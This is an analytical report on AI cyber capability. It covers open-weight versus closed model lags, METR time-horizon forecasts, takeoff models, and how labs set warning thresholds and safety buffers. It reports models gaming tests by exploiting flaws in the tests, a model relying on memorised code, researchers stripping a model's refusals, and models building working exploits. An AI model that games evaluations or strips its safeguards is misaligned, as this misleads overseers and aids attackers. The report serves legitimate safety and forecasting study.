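The lag varies irregularly in Raschka's count. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. It was the best US open-weight model as of 3 December, but the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind. Both figures are useful for comparing national industries, but a defender should use the 64 days, because attackers can download whichever model is best.

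Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Counting from those earlier dates would lengthen the lags. The useful buffer would be longer only if the company told defenders what its model could do or let some of them use it.

Hardware can also add to the buffer. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. By Mozilla's scores, the best open-weight model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip is 23 points below. Most people who download the largest models therefore can't run them at home, but they can rent the machines, and the running costs are low. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2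 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The estimates also depend on elicitation, testers' efforts to get the best performance out of a model. AISI made no special effort to adapt its methods to the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Better methods found later could bring an open-weight model up to the level of a newer closed one.

Memory can distort the scores in the other direction. Irregular, an AI security firm, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of those runs the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made, so memory explains less than that share of the successes.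 But a model that remembers the original code can spot the change without being very good at finding flaws in unfamiliar software. Closed models do this too, so some of the error may cancel out in comparisons between open and closed models.

### Whether equal scores mean equal danger

Matching scores help measure danger only if the models can do similar harm. In July 2026 the two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a score of 32% and GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. But Kimi K3 reached the last stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models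 reached it on an average of 20. An attacker who wants full control of a machine needs that last stage, so most of the stages Kimi K3 completed would be of little use to him.

Average progress can also make a model look safer than it is. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, far short of the leading US models' 28.5, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker with many targets may need only an occasional success. The network had no active defenders, so this result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company.

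The question became more pressing when GLM-5.3 seemed to match Claude Mythos Preview, a model that people had described as a disaster in the wrong hands. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it restricted access and warned that the fallout could be severe if such abilities spread. Three days later Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that criminals or hostile states getting hold of the model would be "an actual disaster". Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos because attackers could exploit previously unknown flaws in nearly all software.

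On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay publishing the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic then ran the model on ExploitBench, where it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so on this one test an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview in a little under five months.

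Other tests put GLM-5.3 further from the frontier. It completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the tests weren't identical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai wanted a better coding agent, and the training data and exercises it added also made the model very good at finding exploits. Such targeted training can shorten the lag on one dangerous ability without shortening it on others.

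An open-weight model with an equal score can also be more dangerous, because users can remove its refusals. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals, and the model could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, since it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. In its tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, to build an exploit. This cost $20.40 and took eight hours of computer work and 20 minutes of human attention.

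If the April warnings were right and the scores meant what they seemed to, serious harm should have followed the release. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued more than a month after the parameters came out that little had changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview itself in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would be an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a new kind of disaster.

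The experience with GLM-5.3 is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions about open-weight models, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if such a model had been released in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had known for months what such a model could do, and some had used closed models to find and fix flaws. September may have been quiet because the ability was never very dangerous, because the buffer worked, or because criminals needed more than a month to put a new tool to use.

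### Black October

In October 2026 so many security problems became public that people in the industry called the month "Black October". Most of the alarming numbers are counts of disclosed flaws, weaknesses that somebody has found and reported. Microsoft's October update fixed 1,413 of them, more than it had fixed in all of 2025, according to Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti*, a Czech security column. Anthropic's Claude apparently helped find many of those flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*.

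The two best-known flaws were in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Security researchers had raised the possibility of such an attack as early as 2004 but couldn't make one work. Sundararajan's *Black October* credits the discovery to two groups of defenders, the AI firm Calif, which used OpenAI's frontier models, and Google's security company Wiz, which used its own. Defenders with good models are supposed to find flaws during the adaptation buffer, so a rise in disclosures is partly a sign that they are using it. But a disclosure can also help attackers. Details of the PHP flaws leaked before the fix was ready, and Cloudflare, which protects websites, went from detecting thousands of attempted attacks to millions while some sites were still waiting for a patch.

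The best evidence on successful break-ins, as opposed to attempts, is a Reuters survey of 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms, published in The Business Times as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Most of the firms reported large increases in October, many between 30% and 100%. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, said attacks had tripled from a year earlier, and on a single day it turned away as many victims as in the first half of the year. But Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than in October 2025. Rapid7's incident count rose 41%, while its number of severe incidents stayed level.

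The survey makes it hard to believe that nothing changed. But it doesn't measure how much damage the attacks did, and the firms compared October with different periods, so their figures can't be averaged. A few large thefts could matter more than thousands of minor intrusions. On 29 October hackers stole about $6 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Wilson reports in *What happened in Black October?* that many people blame a North Korean group.

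Some of the harm involved AI. The Center for AI Safety cites a Reuters report of a criminal whose AI agents broke into more than 100 companies, and a warning from Microsoft about a hacker who used an AI tool to attack hundreds of organisations. To connect such attacks with the lag, we would also have to know that the attackers used open-weight models and couldn't have done the same with closed ones. The firms in the Reuters survey didn't identify the attackers' models. Wilson quotes the economist Noah Smith's view that open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, have spread high-quality hacking to people who can't write code. That is a plausible account of what the models make possible, but Smith doesn't trace any particular break-in to one of them.

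The lack of a traced case isn't very reassuring, because attacks with open-weight models are hard to trace. The developer of a closed model may have a record of a criminal's requests, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own machines has the only record. Such attacks could therefore become common well before anyone could prove it.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revised his claim on 30 October, the day after the Binance theft. He still largely stood by it, but he was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable expense. He gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe, and thought Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the others, though the chaos had so far mostly affected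 companies that run large digital products. He still thought that finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI's staff had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who opened it, but Lambert pointed out that a hacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

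## Forecasting the interval in months or years

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a measurement of the past. A company that wants to know how long it has before a model becomes dangerous needs a forecast, and the simplest one assumes that some measured ability will keep doubling at a steady pace. The interval then depends on three numbers:

interval = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

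The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. For example, if a model scores 10 on a scale where danger starts at 80, and scores double every six months, three doublings remain and the interval is 18 months.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known scale for this purpose is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to all its results:

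chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The AI's even chance of success is an average over tasks of about that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

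### From 16 hours to a month or a year

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

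METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached or passed that level. A working month (167 hours) is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, and a working year (2,000 hours) is 7.0 doublings.

| Doubling time | Days to a one-month horizon | Days to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 300 | 620 |
| 4 months | 410 | 850 |
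| 207 days (about seven months) | 700 | 1,440 |

Each interval starts on the date the 16-hour model appeared, which may be well before anyone does the calculation. If that date is 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the shortest interval ends in early February 2027 and the longest in March 2030.

The doubling time contributes slightly more to this spread than the threshold does. Raising the doubling time from 89 to 207 days multiplies the interval by 2.3. Raising the threshold 12-fold, from a month of work to a year, multiplies the interval by only 2.1 because the interval depends on the logarithm of the threshold. A day spent improving the estimate is therefore probably better spent on the doubling time.

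Both thresholds are illustrative. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous when it can do a month of software work, and OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability doesn't mention hours. A planner might prefer a lower threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, suggests that governments revisit their longer timelines once AI can complete "multiweek" software projects alone. If that means two weeks of work, or 80 hours, it is only 2.3 doublings from 16 hours.

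### Uncertainty about the present level

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, but it has few long ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its horizon. METR estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

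An uncertainty of that size matters a great deal when the threshold is close. A one-month horizon is 5.1 doublings above a 5-hour horizon but only 1.3 above a 66-hour one. At four months per doubling, the interval could be from about 160 to 620 days, a wider range than the choice of doubling time produces in the table.

By comparison, METR's best-known mistake was minor. On 3 March 2026 it corrected an error in regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from following random noise. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell from 14.5 hours to 12. A 20% cut adds about a third of a doubling to the forecast interval, or one month if horizons double every 89 days. But METR published the 89-day figure before it found the error, and lower values for the newest models would slow the recent trend somewhat.

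Cheating is harder to correct for. Some agents get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and may change the scores. An evaluator could count a cheating run as a failure or a success, or discard it. In June 2026 METR obtained three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. Adding more tasks wouldn't settle which value to use, because someone would still have to decide whether a model that cheated could have done the task without cheating.

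### What success rate matters for danger

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph which requires only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file, gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview at about 4 hours.

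Starting from 4 hours instead of 16 adds two doublings. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, it would then take about 480 days with an 89-day doubling time, or 1,110 days with a 207-day doubling time, before a model can do a month of work with 80% success. METR has found that the two trends are very similar.

Marcus is right that a 50% success rate is too low for a company deciding whether to hand its accounts to an AI, but it may be too high a threshold for danger, because an attacker with many targets can profit from a model that usually fails. The fitted curve doesn't drop to zero beyond the horizon. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, b equals 1, and the formula gives about a 9% chance of success on a task that takes a person a month. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the range of METR's tasks and could easily be wrong. Even if it is right, a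 dozen attempts at one target wouldn't necessarily be likely to succeed, because GPT-5's results suggest that models fail some tasks every time. A persistent attacker may therefore do better by changing the target than by trying again.

### Uncertainty about the doubling time

The doubling time depends on which years are included. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, with new tasks and newer models, METR estimated 89 days for the whole period since 2024.

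Some of the fast growth in AI time horizons may have been unusually easy to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 reached about 40. A doubling time fitted partly to those years may be too short for the harder tasks above 30 minutes.

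Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each added unit always represents the same increase. If he is right, "exponential progress" describes hours on METR's tasks and doesn't show whether ability itself is exploding or levelling off. Forecasters can still use the hours if the danger threshold is also measured in hours on similar tasks.

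*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that horizons were growing about tenfold a year partly because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once that training took up a sizeable share of the companies' total computation, it could no longer grow so much faster than the rest.

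METR's newest results don't show a general slowdown. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on a set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

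### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. A computer can score them, they don't involve working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges much of this, but Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He also objects that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of people.

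In 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI completes their staff's research tasks. Naam uses these to calculate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons that others had extrapolated from METR's trend were 41 and 33 times as long. A 33-fold error is five doublings, which would take 20 months if the horizon doubled every four months. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon make up the shortfall, but he thinks the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

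OpenAI's data show faster growth than that suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the length at which agents succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is at least the pace in the bottom row of the table. Naam's figures cover June to October and are for 80% success, which depends on very short tasks, so both findings can be right.

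How well these figures apply depends on the kind of work the danger involves. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's general index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is good evidence that AI cannot yet replace a research staff, but weaker evidence about hacking, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and a model can check its own attempts. Hacking resembles METR's tasks more than choosing a research direction does, so METR's trend may be about right for cyberattacks but overstate progress towards automated research.

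### Davidson's model of takeoff

The calculation so far assumes a constant doubling time. If AI helps to build better AI, each doubling might be quicker than the last. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A one-month horizon then arrives after about 365 days instead of 410, and a one-year horizon after about 630 instead of 850. METR found in 2025 that steady exponential growth fitted the data better than a curve that keeps steepening, but AI was doing much less of the research then.

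In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson uses a model to try to calculate the acceleration instead of assuming it. He asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and organisations could arrange it within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. One success such as self-driving cars could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

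A company usually needs an interval with different endpoints from Davidson's. A model can be worth releasing long before AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work, and Davidson thinks AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently by the time it can do all of that work. His result is better read as an estimate of how long the final and most dangerous part of a takeoff would last.

The model divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms, needed to go from 20% of tasks to 100%. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten. The speed is how quickly effective compute grows in the largest training run, which depends on three things that multiply together:

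effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's simple model assumes that people do all the research and that effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude each year, so growing by four orders of magnitude takes eight years. The estimate rises to about 12 years when he models human investment more carefully, including its bottlenecks. It falls to about five when he then assumes that AI does some of the research.

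More effective compute lets AI do more of the tasks involved in improving algorithms and chips. Researchers can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so progress speeds up and effective compute grows faster. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that if AI could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast, and at 40%, about 1.8 times as fast. The tasks that AI still can't do limit the speedup, but their number keeps shrinking. AI's help shortens the whole crossing by a factor of about 2.5.

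Davidson's model gives a gap of five years when every input is set to his best guess. He also ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges he found plausible, and the median gap was 2.9 years. The gap was under 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and over 12.5 years in another tenth. The median is shorter than five years partly because some runs assume that AI able to do everything is fairly easy to train. In those runs the gap can't be large, since today's models are already close to that level. Another reason is that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI is already doing much of that research when the gap begins.

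The size of the gap matters most, but the evidence about its size is thin. Davidson considers one to eight factors of ten plausible, which is two to 16 years at the simple model's speed. As evidence for a small gap, he notes that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. By a standard rule for training language models, a threefold increase in size would require about ten times the computation. Automating part of a job is also difficult because its tasks depend on one another, so AI that can do a fifth of the work may arrive only shortly before AI that can do nearly all of it.

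The case for a large gap is that AI is much better at some tasks than at others. It could automate a fifth of cognitive work by being fast, tireless and good at remembering, without being close to automating the rest. Davidson compares this to farming. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that workers did in 1700, with machines that came nowhere near automating the others. OpenAI's figures seem to fit this case better. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

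The forecast also depends heavily on how much computation it would take to train AI that can do everything. Davidson's median estimate is 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and he gives about a 25% chance that the crossing takes less than a year. If his median were 10^31, the chance would be about 40%. A lower requirement shortens the distance, and it also raises the speed, because companies would start the crossing while using only a small share of the world's chips and could quickly devote more of them to one training run.

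Davidson's model leaves out several factors that could raise or lower his estimate: limits on training data, delays between building an AI and using it, and sudden leaps from new ideas. After adjusting informally for some of these, he keeps a median of three years but widens the range, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. The model also can't predict when AI will become superhuman at deception, or when it will understand its own situation well enough to plan around its developers.

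### How the forecasters compare

The AI Futures Project expects far earlier dates than the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the coding and then the research at a leading AI company. According to Naam, its chart showed that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year.

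In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on earlier questions). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that is 80%. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

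The institute's definition is demanding. AGI must do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so a single stubborn occupation could delay it for years. The AI Futures Project concentrates on coding and research inside AI companies, which AI might automate while it is still a mediocre lawyer. Sarma and colleagues describe how much such choices can matter. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review's text, under human direction and fact-checking.)

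Definitions can't explain the whole disagreement, though. Systems better than any human expert would meet or nearly meet the institute's definition. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks they will more likely than not exist before 2029, two decades before the panel's median date. He and the panel probably disagree about how soon automated AI research would lead to everything else. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions.

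*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), from the institute that runs the panel, reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2050 forecast could still be right, since benchmarks can improve while AI remains unable to do some jobs. But a company should be reluctant to plan around the panel's median when the institute itself thinks it is too late.

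*AI 2027* has a mixed record. One of its curves had the 80% horizon reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025. After GPT-5 came out that August with a horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called the result strong evidence against the curve. The commenter was right about 2025, since GPT-5.2 reached only about 66 minutes in December. But Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 4 hours when Anthropic announced it the following April, so the forecast was only a little over three months early. The scenario's later figures look much worse. Naam quotes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is about one working week and well short of months.

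*AI 2027* may, however, have been too cautious about the speed of AI research. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which Mowshowitz puts several months ahead of the scenario's schedule in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The scenario's dates were therefore too early for task length and too late for research speed, so moving them all in the same direction would not correct both errors.

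Individual researchers have missed in both directions too. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant 8-hour horizons by August, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. For 2026, Mowshowitz reports, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Other forecasters predicted the horizon for tasks that a model answers without writing out its reasoning. Their median prediction was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

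These short-range misses are most of the available record, because the dates forecast for AGI's arrival haven't passed yet. Surveys don't make up for that, because their results are unstable. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart, and rewording the question can shift it by 10 to 15 years. A company deciding whether to plan for 300 days or 700 will learn more by measuring its own models again in three months than by waiting for the next survey.

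## Jumps on capability tests as a warning sign

A company that tests its models every few months has to decide which results to treat as warning signs. A sudden rise in a score may mean that a dangerous ability is close, or only that the test changed.

A useful warning is reliable and comes early enough to act on. Its lead time is how long it comes before a model crosses the danger threshold. A company that needs two months to build safeguards gains little from two weeks of lead time. A reliable warning sign produces few false alarms, where no crossing follows the warning, and few misses, where a model crosses the threshold without one. If the company sets its alarm at a lower score, it will usually get more lead time and fewer misses, but more false alarms.

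### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a model crosses a danger threshold in 10% of quarters. A test catches 80% of the crossings, but it also fires in 20% of the quarters without one. In 100 quarters there are ten crossings, of which the test catches eight. It also fires in 18 of the other 90 quarters. That makes 26 alarms, and only eight of them, or 31%, are right. As a formula:

chance that an alarm is right = b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

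Here b is the share of quarters with a crossing, c is the share of crossings the test detects, and f is the share of quarters without a crossing in which the test gives a false alarm.

Making the test more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught every crossing, only 36% of alarms would be correct. Keeping the original sensitivity but cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise that to 64%. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common crossings are. If they came in 30% of quarters, 63% of the original test's alarms would be correct. Nobody knows b, the actual share of quarters with a crossing. Anthropic published its first thresholds in September 2023, so the industry has little more than a dozen quarters of experience, and people disagree about which of them contained a crossing.

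An alarm that is right 31% of the time is still useful, because it triples the estimated risk. Without an alarm, the risk falls to under 3%. A sensible company would therefore respond to an alarm with something cheap, such as a more careful test, before doing anything expensive. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, two alarms would be right 64% of the time. But if the answers to two hacking tests have both leaked onto the internet, the tests' errors aren't independent, and the second alarm would add very little information.

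### Safety buffers

No company tests its models continuously, so a model could cross a threshold between one round of tests and the next. Google DeepMind designed the 2024 version of its framework to prevent this. The company defined a critical capability level, then planned a set of easier tests, called early-warning evaluations, that it was confident a model would pass while still some distance from that level. The distance, or safety buffer, was a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The company aimed to repeat the tests at both of these intervals. If a model passed before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause the model's deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

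Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so a sixfold buffer begins at 100. The company tests a model at 90 units, and the alarm doesn't go off. It goes off at the next test, at 540 units, but the model is then only a tenth short of the danger level. If the company had tested at 100 units instead of 90, the full sixfold rise would have remained. A buffer as wide as the gap between tests guarantees an alarm before the crossing, but it doesn't guarantee any particular lead time. With the same buffer, testing at every doubling would leave at least a threefold rise.

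All this assumes that the company knows what score a model will get when it is one-sixth of the way to a level that no model has reached, which the company can't observe in advance. It also assumes that ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. An ability that appears abruptly could go from absent to dangerous within the buffer.

Anthropic's first policy had a tighter testing schedule than Google's. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of how the company changed that policy, quotes the 2023 rule that Anthropic would test after every fourfold jump in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. A thousandfold rise in effective compute would lead to about five rounds of tests, compared with about four on Google's schedule. Testing during training also addresses METR's concern that a model may be dangerous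 before anyone releases it. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month limit to six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. The critique objects that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, instead of promising one at least every six months.

### What the companies require now

Both companies now rely more on judgement to decide when a review is due. By February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* said only that the company intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". Under version 3.1, from April 2026, Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, although it may skip this for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. It fully assesses a later version of the same model only if that version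 is materially more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide whether this is needed, it runs lighter checks on various versions of the model as training continues.

The buffer still exists, but its size is no longer fixed. An alert threshold, which may be based on expert opinion as well as scores, should flag that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold. It may also move the threshold after an alert if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable. This is a reasonable way to deal with false alarms, which could easily outnumber true ones, but a company with a model ready to sell has a motive to decide that an alarm was false. Outsiders could judge such decisions better if Google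 published both the old and new thresholds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not the company has a new model. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only its staff use, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research, however long staff have already been using it.

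Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and its competitors probably can't either. Testing at a fixed multiple of effective compute had one advantage over relying on judgement, because staff had to test a model even when nobody suspected anything.

### A jump in hacking ability

The best public record of an actual jump comes from AISI, which tracks the 80% time horizon of frontier models on hacking tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was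 left out. Both the November and February figures describe trends over a longer period, so the revision doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April and beat both trends by a wide margin. The November estimate implied that the horizon would grow by about a fifth in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the February estimate implied about a third. AISI could not say whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

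AISI also couldn't say precisely how large the jump was. It had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tests could detect the jump but had almost no room left to measure further improvement. To keep its results comparable over time, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which lowers scores. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

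The results were clearer on a harder test, The Last Ones, which is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack runs from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

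The simulated network is small and has no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to it. Still, the result shows that Mythos Preview could attack networks of that kind without human help, which no earlier model in the tests had managed.

### Whether partial scores gave warning

Counting only completed attacks gave no warning, because the count jumped from zero to three. Partial scores seem at first to be a better warning sign. By February a model could complete half the steps, so it was reasonable to expect that a later one would complete them all.

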